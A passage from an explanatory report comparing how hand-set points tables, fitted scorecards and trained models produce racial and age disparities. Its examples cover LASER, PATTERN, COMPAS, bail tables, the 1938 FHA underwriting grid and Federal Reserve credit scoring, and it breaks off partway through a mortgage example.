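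All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including the claim of discrimination. The evidence did not establish that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners. The court below had dismissed the whole case because Ewert had not shown that the tools probably gave false results. The majority did not require such proof for the statutory claim, so an agency can break the statutory duty by ignoring a credible doubt about a score, even if the score later turns out to be accurate. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only record-keeping, so the service had to record a prisoner's test score correctly but did not have to find out whether the test worked.

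The majority's approach suits scores well because the person being scored can almost never prove bias. Ewert had his own results, but testing the tools required the results and later conduct of many other prisoners, and the service held those records.

### The Los Angeles "chronic offender" points

The Los Angeles police used a score that was much closer to being purely hand-designed. Under a programme called LASER, which began in 2011, analysts ranked people as possible "chronic offenders", originally using a short formula.

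| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Violent crime on record | 5 |
| Each police contact | 1 |

Analysts gave officers bulletins about the people with the most points, and officers looked out for them. Each stop added a point, and a higher rank gave officers another reason to stop that person again. Suppose two men each have ten points because both are on parole and listed as gang members. One lives where police patrol heavily, and officers stop him six times in a year without finding anything. He now has 16 points, more than the other man would have even with an earlier handgun arrest.

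The loop described earlier, in which a model retrains on its own results, requires learning because it works by changing the model's weights. In Los Angeles, the score's results affected one of its own inputs, so this feedback did not require any change in the weights. The same can happen with any score, hand-designed or trained, that counts contacts with the agency using it.

In March 2019 the Inspector General, who oversees the police department for a civilian commission, published a review of LASER. It found that officers in different parts of the city chose and recorded chronic offenders inconsistently. About 44% of the people on the chronic offender list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime, although LASER was meant to focus on gun violence. The department had already suspended the list in August 2018, and it ended LASER in April 2019.

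The formula makes the 44% figure less surprising. A gang member on parole with ten recorded stops scores 20, the same as someone who meets all four five-point criteria and has no recorded stops. Nobody fitted these points to data on later shootings, so there was no evidence that ten stops predicted a shooting as well as a violent crime and a handgun arrest together.

The choice of inputs also matters, because gang membership was often a police judgement and stops reflected where officers patrolled. However, it is hard to blame any racial disparity in the list on the formula alone, because selection was inconsistent and some of the disparity may have come from officers who picked people in other ways.

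### PATTERN, a fitted scorecard

The US federal prison system uses a fitted scorecard called PATTERN, a type of tool that Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners rated as low or minimum risk can use credits for completing programmes to leave prison earlier. The developers used regression to fit the points to the records of people released from federal prisons between 2009 and 2015. The labels were a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years and, for a separate violence score, an arrest for a violent offence. Men and women have separate tables. These are some of the points on the men's form from the Federal Bureau of Prisons.

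| Fact about the prisoner | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 35 | 20 |
| Aged 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Over 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 criminal history points | 16 | 6 |
| 10 to 12 criminal history points | 32 | 12 |
| More than 12 criminal history points | 40 | 15 |
| Serious violence in the past five years | 7 | 14 |

(Criminal history points come from the federal sentencing rules and depend mainly on earlier sentences.)

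The form treats young people much as the Canadian one does. A 25-year-old with no criminal history points gets 35 general points for age, while a man over 60 with ten to 12 criminal history points gets 32 for his record. In the violent score, being under 26 adds more points than the worst possible criminal history. A regression on American records and a Canadian table based on a 1987 sample both penalize young people heavily, so the penalty is not just a prejudice of the officials who wrote the Canadian rules. If one group is younger on average, either method will tend to give it higher scores.

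The points also rise in equal steps, with each younger age band adding seven general points and each band of criminal history adding eight. Real risk is unlikely to be so regular, so the form's designers still influenced the score even though a computer did the fitting.

Developers chose the inputs to PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons. In January 2020, after critics warned that the tool would widen racial gaps, the Justice Department removed two inputs, a prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction and whether the prisoner had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. Age at first arrest depends partly on how heavily police patrol the place where someone grew up.

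The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, published a revalidation of the tool in December 2021. It found that the tool was not calibrated across races, even though its points had been fitted to data. The general score overestimated risk for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while the violent score underestimated it for some minority groups.

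One possible reason is that people whom the police pursue more readily can acquire the same record after committing fewer crimes, as in the earlier example of the two districts. A table that gives a Black man and a white man 32 points for the same record may therefore overestimate the risk from the Black man. The revalidation compared predictions with arrests rather than crimes, so label bias could make the true overestimate larger than the measured one.

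This explanation doesn't fit the violent score, where some errors were in the opposite direction. Arrests for serious violence may depend less on where police patrol than arrests for drugs or minor offences do, but the revalidation does not show that this caused the difference. Its results do rule out a single verdict that PATTERN is biased for or against a group, because the answer changes with the outcome being predicted.

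### What audits without a comparison model cannot settle

Disparities in points-based scores could come from the choice of inputs, the points assigned to them, or differences in past policing and offending that any score would reflect. An audit that reports only a score's results for each group measures the combined effect of these sources.

An invented example shows what it would take to separate the causes of a gap between groups. Suppose a prison scale rates 15% of group A and 6% of group B as maximum security, and group A makes up a quarter of all prisoners. A researcher keeps the same inputs but refits their weights to recent records, moving the cut-off so that the same number of people are rated maximum security. The shares become 12% and 7%. The gap has fallen from nine percentage points to five, so the old weights accounted for four percentage points. The researcher then drops age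 and refits again, and the shares become 9% and 8%. Using age accounted for another four percentage points, which leaves a gap of one.

But another scale could start from the same 15% and 6% and still have those figures after refitting. Its points would then not be the cause of the gap, and replacing them would not narrow it. An auditor who had only the original figures could not tell the two scales apart.

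None of the audits described here compared bias in a hand-designed score with bias in a trained model. The Canadian service came closest in 2014, when it examined a version of its scale with new weights for women, but it never used that version. In Los Angeles, someone would first have had to decide what the points were supposed to predict before making a comparison.

Refitting the points can separate their effect from that of the inputs, but it cannot show whether the remaining gap comes from behaviour or from policing, because the new points are based on the same arrests and incident reports as the old ones. To find out, researchers need a measure that police and guards don't control, such as confidential surveys in which prisoners report what they have done and what others have done to them.

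## Simple and complex models tested on the same defendants

Testing several techniques on the same people is the most direct way to separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the data. In criminal justice, researchers have done this mostly with records from Broward County, Florida. Those records became public through the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial score that Chouldechova studied.

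### How COMPAS works

Northpointe (now Equivant) developed COMPAS in the 1990s from an older risk questionnaire. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions put to defendants after arrest. One asks whether their parents ever went to jail, and another how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software returns scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

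Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula that the developer's documentation gives for the violence score:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight. The last three inputs are subscales, which combine nine, 12 and five questionnaire items. The company publishes neither the weights nor how it combines the answers, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still describes the weights as unexplained. Equivant has said that its predictions use only six inputs, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It may be counting each subscale as one input.

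Rudin and her colleagues suspect that even the published formula is inaccurate. If it were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie along a straight line. Instead, each year of age seems to lower the violence score by about 0.2 up to age 22, but by only 0.025 after 48. They could not confirm this because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers.

COMPAS therefore fits neither of the usual categories, written rules and machine learning. People chose its questions and grouped them using criminological research, and its last step is a weighted sum, as in any points table. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS is not a modern machine-learning method, although it has been central to the debate about them. Outsiders can't tell whether the company's experts or a regression set the weights, but COMPAS is probably closest to a fitted scorecard with its points hidden.

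### ProPublica's test and the developer's reply

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Their news organisation, ProPublica, had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets, and as flagged if they had a medium or high score.

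These results come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

Equivant objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these error rates did not account for the difference in how often the two groups reoffended. It also argued that a COMPAS score means much the same for defendants of either race. Researchers in The Washington Post (2016) checked this second claim with about 5,000 of the same defendants. Among those with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

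Both sides had their figures roughly right, which is possible for the mathematical reasons given earlier. Chouldechova's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates the outcome rates account for. If, in each group, COMPAS had been correct about the same share of flagged people and missed the same share of reoffenders as it did for all defendants together, its false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap of 16 percentage points is about three-quarters of the actual one.

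ProPublica's other main evidence was a regression. Among defendants alike in age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues object that the regression did not capture the curved relationship between age and the score. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a poorly modelled effect of age can look like an effect of race. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect from the general score, they found that race hardly helped to predict the remainder. Boosted trees had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it.

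*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods meant to isolate cause and effect, and estimated bias in the COMPAS dataset at 12% to 19% against Black people and 5% to 9% against Hispanic people. These methods can control only for recorded factors, and the public data omit most of the COMPAS questionnaire. The estimates may therefore include the effects of factors such as unemployment, which is covered in the questionnaire and differs between groups.

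### Two inputs and untrained people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS needed so much information. They recruited people online with no background in criminal justice to read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, 1,000 in all. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

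Participants were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%, but with 1,000 defendants, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that a simple formula matched this accuracy using two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions.

The racial pattern was similar too. Participants wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, even though they weren't told anyone's race. Dressel told Popular Science that earlier convictions probably caused this, because Black people in the United States are more likely to have them. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a paper on language models in a simulated court, describes COMPAS as no more accurate or fair than the simple two-input model.

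Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%. Without feedback after each answer, participants' accuracy fell to 62%. On three other datasets, however, the algorithms were more accurate than people. The near-tie between people and COMPAS is therefore partly due to the particular dataset and experimental design, and it doesn't show that judges could do without statistics.

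### Select, regress and round

Jung and colleagues asked a related question about bail, using the two-input court table shown at the start. Someone with little statistical training can carry out their method, "select, regress and round", with free software.

1. **Select.** The program starts with no inputs and adds one at a time. At each step it picks the input that most improves the fit, after a penalty for making the model larger, and it stops at a number the designer has chosen.
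2. **Regress.** The program fits a logistic regression to the chosen inputs alone. This version of the regression penalises large coefficients, so it can shrink a weak one to zero.
3. **Round.** The designer turns the coefficients into whole-number points with the rounding formula given earlier.

Rounding can considerably change the weight of a single input in the table. With a maximum of three points, any input whose coefficient is less than a sixth of the largest gets no points. An input just above a sixth gets one point, a third of the maximum, which doubles its relative weight. If that input were unstable housing, rounding alone would double the penalty on poorer defendants, even if the table's overall accuracy barely changed.

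Jung and colleagues tested the court table on 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from 2010 to 2015. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers built their rules on a third of the cases, using only defendants whom judges had released without bail. They compared the table with a random forest and a regression that could each use 64 facts about the case and the defendant.

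With a cut-off of 3.5, the table would release 79% of defendants without bail, and an estimated 13.0% would miss a court date, compared with 13.3% under the judges. A third fewer people would face bail. The table did almost exactly as well as the forest at every cut-off, and for nearly every judge, some version of it would have released more people with fewer missed court dates. One reason is that the judges were inconsistent, with some releasing over 90% of defendants and others only half.

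The 13.0% figure is an estimate because nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome when the table agreed with the judge. Otherwise, they used a statistical model's prediction of what the defendant would have done. The prediction could be too optimistic if judges had noticed something that wasn't in the files, such as a defendant's hostility in court. As a check, they repeated the estimate for each judge separately. For judges who agreed with the table in almost 80% of cases, the estimate relied little on prediction and was still 12% to 14%.

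These results weaken the case for giving a bail model dozens of inputs that might act as proxies, since adding 62 inputs barely improved accuracy. But the results are for all defendants combined, and the table and the random forest could release the same number of people while wrongly holding different numbers of Black defendants.

### Readable models against complex ones

In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), Wang, Han and colleagues in Rudin's research group compared a wider range of models and checked some of them by race. They used data on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of new offence over six months and over two years. In Kentucky, they counted a new offence only if it led to a conviction, but in Broward they counted any new charge because the sample was too small to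 count only convictions.

Their simplest models came from RiskSLIM, a program that looks for the best whole-number points directly instead of rounding afterwards. The researchers turned each fact into a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was 31 or younger, then used a regression to shortlist up to about 20 of them. RiskSLIM searched combinations of points from −5 to 5 for the one that best fitted the records, stopping when it had come close to the best possible answer or run for 1,000 seconds.

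These are its tables for any new offence within two years.

| Broward County | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger | 1 | Two or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 | Three or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Any charge in the past three years | 1 | Five or more earlier arrests | 1 |

In both places, the estimated chance of a new offence is 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)), or 12% for a score of 0, 27% for 1, 50% for 2 and 73% for 3.

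The next table gives the chance that each model ranked a person who reoffended above one who didn't. The Explainable Boosting Machine is a trained model that mostly adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can inspect the curves one by one.

| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
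| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that readable models predict about as well as complex ones. That holds for the Explainable Boosting Machine, but less clearly for short points tables. In Broward, each figure varied by about 0.02 depending on which people the researchers held back for testing, so most of the differences between models there mean little. The Kentucky figures varied by less than 0.005, and boosted trees beat both points tables by about 0.05.

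Wang and colleagues used only the Kentucky data to examine differences by race, because the Broward sample was too small to divide. They compared the Public Safety Assessment with two models they had trained, RiskSLIM and the Explainable Boosting Machine. In predicting any new offence, both trained models were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. The Public Safety Assessment was too, except at the highest scores, which few people had.

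The results were different for violent offences, where the Explainable Boosting Machine, the most complex of the three, failed the calibration test. Its outcome rates rose and fell irregularly and differed between the groups, possibly because only 3.4% of people had a new violent conviction. The RiskSLIM table was more or less calibrated. Black defendants had somewhat more new convictions than white defendants with the same Public Safety Assessment score, so if anything the assessment understated their measured risk relative to white defendants.

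All three models ranked people about equally well within each race, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.021. As with the Canadian prison scale, this is little evidence of whether the models are biased between groups. Wang and colleagues chose not to compare false positive rates, because those require a single cut-off and the scores they were studying had many levels. They also rejected a similar test for such scores, because it counts a difference in earlier offences between groups as unfairness in the model. Their study therefore can't show whether a readable model would have had a smaller gap than COMPAS on ProPublica's measure.

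Changing the place had a larger effect than changing the technique. Wang and colleagues' five complex models were within 0.02 of one another in each place. When the researchers trained the same models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the figures for any new offence within two years fell by 0.035 to 0.060, and they fell by 0.051 to 0.086 when the researchers did the reverse.

The two RiskSLIM tables can give the same person very different risk estimates. A 25-year-old whose only earlier arrest was two years ago, for one misdemeanour, gets two points and a 50% risk from the Broward table, but no points and a 12% risk from the Kentucky table. A 50-year-old with five felony convictions, all more than ten years old, gets 12% in Broward and 73% in Kentucky. Some of the difference comes from how each table defines a new offence, but the same program produced both tables. If one group of defendants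 is younger and another has longer records, the choice of training data can determine which group gets higher risk estimates.

### Problems with the records

Much of this research relies on data from a single county, and the data contain errors. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and court records and found that almost 4% were wrong. It also made a larger error, which was discovered later. It meant to drop people it had followed for less than two years, but it kept those who had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

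The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it makes the predictions look more impressive. At the corrected reoffending rate, if the error rates stay the same, only about 52% of COMPAS's flags would be correct, compared with 61% in ProPublica's figures. COMPAS would still be right about 66% of the time overall, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time. COMPAS, a two-input formula and untrained people all get about two-thirds of cases right on the uncorrected data, which may be because nothing in the records predicts re-arrest very well. Their similar accuracy is weak evidence that the three methods treat people alike.

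Detention also distorts the records, because people can't easily be arrested for a new crime while they are in jail. If judges detained more of the defendants with high scores, some of them would have avoided a new arrest only because they were in jail, and they would count as false positives. If this happened more often to Black defendants, part of the gap ProPublica found would come from the judges' decisions.

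Comparing models on these files also cannot detect a bias in the label that all the models share. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that research on fair algorithms often neglects such problems with crime data. Kentucky's convictions are a stricter measure than arrests, but police still have to arrest someone before a court can convict them. Mayson argues in the Yale Law Journal that the same problem affects the intuitive predictions judges have always made, and that the law may have to stop acting on risks that nobody can measure without racial distortion.

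### Changing the inputs

If data and inputs cause most of the disparity, changing the inputs should change the disparity even when the technique stays the same. Jabri (2019) tested this in *Predictive Power at What Cost?* with Broward records from 2013 to 2016. Adding facts about defendants' neighbourhoods, the kind of input Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warned about, barely improved the predictions but substantially widened the gaps in false positive rates between races and between richer and poorer defendants.

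Using fewer inputs does not remove the disparity, however. Rudin and colleagues built a simple, easy-to-read model that used only age, and by ProPublica's measure it was as unfair as COMPAS. Black defendants in Broward were younger, so a rule that flags young people will wrongly flag more Black defendants.

The type of model still has some effect on fairness. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) trained several kinds of model on parole data from Georgia. The models differed noticeably in fairness, and none was best on every measure. The Explainable Boosting Machine's trouble with violent offences in Kentucky also suggests that the type of model matters. But neither study found that complex models are consistently less fair than simple ones.

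Language models make it harder to compare simple and complex models on the same data. The recent paper *AgenticSimLaw* has several language models debate, as if in a juvenile court, whether a young offender will be arrested again within three years. The models receive a table of facts about the person, as a random forest would. But they have also been trained on enormous amounts of text, including text about crime and race, so they draw on more data than a random forest given the same table.

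*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) studies programs written by these models, including some that predict reoffending from COMPAS records. Such a program may look just like a rule an official wrote. The paper counts age as a protected attribute, along with sex and race. By that standard, the court table, the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS would all raise concerns, because each gives younger people more points.

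On this evidence, racial disparities in predicting reoffending depend much more on the label, the inputs and the population than on whether the model is simple or complex. The evidence is strongest for fitted tables and trained models, because none of these studies tested points that officials had chosen without data, as DUO's officials did. The points in the RiskSLIM tables and the Public Safety Assessment look hand-written but come from statistics. Dressel and Farid's participants are the nearest substitute, since they relied on their own judgement, and their mistakes also fell more heavily on Black defendants. Researchers could test this directly at little expense by asking experienced court officials to write a points table for Broward County before seeing the records, then comparing its errors with those of a random forest on the same defendants.

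## Credit scoring: written rating rules, scorecards and trained models

The comparisons in criminal justice did not include scoring tables whose points officials had set by judgement. American mortgage lending relied on such a table in the 1930s. Lenders later moved to fitted scorecards and then began trying trained models, so credit is one of the few fields with evidence on all three kinds of scoring.

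### The housing administration's rating grid

The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) contains the rules this US government agency used to decide which home loans to insure. For an owner-occupied house, staff rated 27 features in four categories: the property, its location, the borrower, and a "mortgage pattern" that combined the first three with the terms of the loan. For each feature they marked one of six columns, "Reject" or 1 to 5, and each numbered column was worth a set number of points. These were the points for location.

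| Feature of the location | Column 1 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative economic stability | 8 | 40 |
| Protection from adverse influences | 4 | 20 |
| Transportation | 2 | 10 |
| Appeal | 2 | 10 |
| Freedom from special hazards | 1 | 5 |
| Civic, social and commercial centres | 1 | 5 |
| Utilities and conveniences | 1 | 5 |
| Taxes and special assessments | 1 | 5 |

A location with fewer than 50 points failed, and so did one with a single "Reject".

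Race affected the mark mainly under "protection from adverse influences". The manual told valuators to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and to predict whether they would move in. A hill or a wide road could raise the mark because it kept out "inharmonious racial groups", a phrase already in the agency's *1936 Underwriting Manual*. Race also affected the mark for civic centres, since the manual treated a neighbourhood as less stable if its children went to school with many pupils of "an incompatible racial element". The manual stated as a general rule that a change in racial occupancy lowers property values, but the passage gives no figures.

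The effect of these marks depended on the town. Suppose a location is in column 4 for everything, which gives it 80 points. If a valuator moves protection and civic centres down to column 1 because of who lives nearby, the total falls to 65 and the location still passes. But only locations in the strongest local economies could get the full 40 points for economic stability. Elsewhere a chief valuator set a lower maximum, which could be as low as 10. With a maximum of 20, the same location would start with 64 points, and the two lower marks would reduce it to 49, one point short of passing.

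Valuators could also reject a location outright, and under the manual they were not to hesitate to do so where it had little or no protection from adverse influences. A location that passed could still cause the loan to be rejected, because the weakest of the three categories counted for up to 27 of the 100 points in the final rating and the strongest for at most 16.

The points left plenty of room for opinion. The manual describes its system as "not a formula which can be applied without discrimination", meaning without discernment. It advised staff to form an overall opinion of a category and then check it against the marks for each feature. Some of the points may therefore have served to justify a conclusion staff had already reached. The agency made the manual public but forbade chief valuators to reveal their ratings of towns to borrowers or lenders.

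The system could also apply one judgement to many applicants, even without a computer. Local offices drew neighbourhoods on maps and rated typical sites in each. Examiners then used the maps to pick out applications to reject before anyone had inspected the house.

The forecast about property values may have been partly self-fulfilling. If the agency refused to insure loans in mixed neighbourhoods, buyers there would have found it harder to borrow and prices would probably have fallen. A model trained on those prices could then have learned the penalty that officials had written into the grid.

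### A low-rated postal area in Atlanta

The location rating depended on the neighbours' race, so a white family buying a house in a mixed area could lose points too. Similarly, Amoco refused a petrol credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta. She sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (*Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co*, 1980).

Amoco's computer scored applicants on 38 factors. One was a rating from 1 to 5 for the applicant's postal area, based on how often Amoco's customers there had fallen behind with payments. It is unclear from the judgment whether a person or a program set these ratings. A rating of 3 had no effect, while 1 or 2 counted against the applicant. Mrs Cherry's area was rated 1, and both sides accepted that she would have got the card if she had lived in an area rated 3 or higher and nothing else had been different.

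Her expert showed that Amoco rejected more applicants in areas with larger non-white populations. Judge Orinda Dale Evans accepted that a credit applicant could challenge a rule based on its effects without proving intent, but she found this evidence insufficient. It measured the effect of all 38 factors together, and it described the residents of each area, who might differ from the people who applied to Amoco. Neither side could have supplied the applicants' race, because the law barred Amoco from asking about it.

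The judge then looked at the map herself and saw no distinct racial pattern. Amoco had given low ratings to all the mostly non-white areas in the central part of the city's postal region, but also to many white ones, and 60% of the people in the low-rated areas were white.

The 60% figure doesn't show that the ratings affected Black and white residents equally. If the wider population was 25% Black and 75% white, for example, Black residents would make up 40% of the people in low-rated areas and be twice as likely as white residents to live in one. The judge described a better test, comparing Black and white people whose incomes would qualify them for a card, but she had no data for it and ruled for Amoco.

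Amoco's area ratings were more like Burgess's parole table than the housing administration's grid, because they were based on past outcomes. They also gave everyone in an area the same mark. If Amoco turned away most applicants from areas rated 1, it would have opened few new accounts there, and a reliable payer like the one it may have refused could not have improved the area's record.

### How a lender builds a scorecard

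A modern fitted scorecard takes all its points from repayment records, and US credit rules treat it separately from a "judgmental" system. Companies rarely publish their scorecards, but for a study that Congress had ordered, the Federal Reserve built one that imitated the industry's methods. Its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the steps.

The staff first defined the label. They obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 2003, and updated records for most of them from December 2004. They classed people as bad payers if any account had gone at least 90 days overdue or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession or collection. Good payers had no late payments, or at most one that was 30 days late. When fitting the model, the staff left out everyone in between and people with too little credit history to score, which left 200,437 people.

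They then divided these people into three groups and built a separate table for each. The first group had "thin" files, with at most two accounts. People in the other two groups had at least three accounts. One of these groups had a serious problem on file, such as a debt in collection, and the other had clean files.

The next step was *banding*. For each of 312 possible inputs, such as the age of a person's oldest account, a program tried every way of cutting the range in two. It kept the cut that best separated good payers from bad ones, then tried to cut each part again, and stopped when no further cut made a statistically significant difference. A decision tree grows in much the same way, except that this program handled one input at a time. It also rejected any cut that would make risk rise and then fall along the range, so people still decided what shape the relationship between the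 input and risk could take.

Finally, the program added inputs one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the predictions, and a logistic regression set the points for each band. The three tables used 19 inputs in total. More points mean a better chance of repayment. These are some of the points for people with clean files.

| Fact in the credit file | Points |
|---|---|
| Never late with a payment | 2.70 |
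| Last late payment 6 to 9 months ago | 1.70 |
| Owes 15–20% of the limit on cards and similar credit | −0.25 |
| Owes the whole limit or more | −1.51 |
| Accounts 16 to 33 months old on average | 0.77 |
| Accounts 153 to 224 months old on average | 1.57 |

A person with no late payments, a balance of 15–20% of the limit, accounts averaging two years old, modest credit limits and one recent credit application would get 2.89 points, including a fixed starting amount. The chance of being a good payer is 1/(1 + e^(−2.89)), or about 95%, so the risk is 5.3%. If the accounts averaged 13 years old instead, the total would be 3.69 and the risk 2.4%.

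The lender still has to choose a cut-off. If it accepted risks of up to 5%, it would lend to the second person and refuse the first, although both have always paid on time.

Commercial scorecards probably involve more human judgement than the central bank's, because their developers often use their experience to adjust what the automatic rules produce. The bank avoided such adjustments so that others could see exactly how its model worked.

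### Testing whether the inputs stood in for race

Credit files don't record race. The Federal Reserve obtained it from applications for Social Security cards, which it could match to 90% of the people with credit scores. (Before 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so the staff had to estimate which older applicants would have chosen a category that came later.)

On a scale from 0 to 100 that showed each person's place in the ranking, Black people scored on average 28.3 points lower than non-Hispanic white people. More than half of this gap arose because Black people more often had thin files or, especially, serious problems on file. Another 7.7 points came from differences in payment history among people scored with the same table.

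A gap this large does not show that the inputs were acting as proxies for race. The Federal Reserve tested for proxies by refitting the points on white people alone. If an input predicts repayment only because it is correlated with race, it should lose its predictive power when everyone in the data is the same race. In a second version of the test, the staff fitted the points on everyone and included race in the regression, but left it out when calculating scores.

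The scores hardly changed. The average for Black people rose by 0.1 points in both versions, and the scores of only about 2% of all people changed by five points or more. The rule in the last version of the student example would have failed this test, because a model fitted on one group alone would have given no points for the rule's two facts.

However, a score can pass the test and still have a large racial gap. Suppose a missed payment raises the risk of default equally in two groups, but 40% of one group and 20% of the other have missed one. Fitting the points on either group alone would give the same penalty for a missed payment, but a person in the first group would be twice as likely to get it.

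Changing the inputs made little difference either. Removing any single input usually changed a group's average by a point or less, because other inputs carried much the same information. The staff also tried adding each remaining candidate, and none changed the average score of Black people by more than 0.39 points in any of the three tables. In the Broward County research, by contrast, adding neighbourhood data widened racial gaps. All 312 candidates here came from credit files and none described where a person lived, so the result is weak evidence about inputs from other sources.

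The average age of a person's accounts, however, did partly stand in for the person's own age. Among people of the same age, older accounts predicted good repayment more strongly than they did in the population as a whole. The ordinary model therefore gave account age too little weight, and people aged 62 or over unexpectedly scored about 1.5 points lower than in a model that controlled for age.

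The same input hurt recent immigrants more, because they have short American credit histories whatever their age. They repaid better than their scores predicted. When the staff removed the age of accounts from the table for clean files, recent immigrants' average score on that table rose by 6.7 points, and their gap with people born in the United States fell from 14.6 points to 7.6. Removing such inputs from all three tables lowered the model's main measure of how well it separated good payers from bad ones only from 73.0 to 72.8. This loss of accuracy seems small next to the benefit for immigrants, though the central bank treated it as a reason for caution.

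The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers, by contrast, repaid less reliably, on average, than other people with the same scores, so the scores understated their recorded risk. But Black borrowers also appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. More expensive loans are harder to repay, so some of their defaults may result from the terms lenders gave them. The study lacked data on wealth and employment, which might also explain part of the difference.

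### FICO's case and the reply

FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, says its score is neutral. It publishes a summary of a paper by Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens (2021), *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and FICO's Role*, which concludes that the score contains no proxies for protected groups. According to the paper, FICO's own tests showed that people in these groups did not get lower scores than others who were equally likely to repay. The paper also warns that many newer machine-learning methods are opaque and raise fair-lending concerns that the FICO score does not.

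FICO has a commercial interest in both conclusions, because lenders that switch to machine learning may stop buying its score. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. The paper reports that FICO itself uses machine learning to find predictive inputs, which people review before adding them to a traditional scorecard.

Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that each of the five factors in the FICO score has a disparate impact. Payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and types of credit 10% each. They also blame past defaults on risky loan products rather than on borrowers, which challenges the use of default as the label as well as the choice of inputs.

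These two positions conflict less than they appear to. FICO claims, roughly, that its scores are calibrated, while Rice and Swesnik object to who ends up with low scores. The central bank's results give some support to both. The inputs to its model did not act as proxies for race, but payment history, the most heavily weighted factor in the FICO score, accounted for 70% of the gap between Black and white people scored with the same table. However, the central bank's model was not FICO's, and testing how well a score predicts defaults cannot settle whether those defaults reflect unfair loans.

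### Random forests and logistic regression on American mortgages

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) is the main American study of what happens when lenders replace older statistical models with machine learning. It uses US mortgage records to compare default predictions for the same borrowers from logistic regression and from machine-learning models, chiefly a random forest. The new model lowered the estimated risk of a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of other borrowers.

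This could happen for two reasons. A more flexible model might fit the real relationship between the inputs and default more closely. Or it might infer a borrower's group from combinations of other inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call *triangulation*. A lender forbidden to use race would have more reason to worry about the second.

An invented example shows how a model's flexibility alone can create a gap between groups. Suppose the risk of default depends only on a measure of debt and rises more and more steeply as debt increases. Groups A and B each have 100 borrowers and the same average debt, but debt varies more in group B.

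| Debt | Actual default rate | Best straight-line estimate | Borrowers in A | Borrowers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 10 | 40 |
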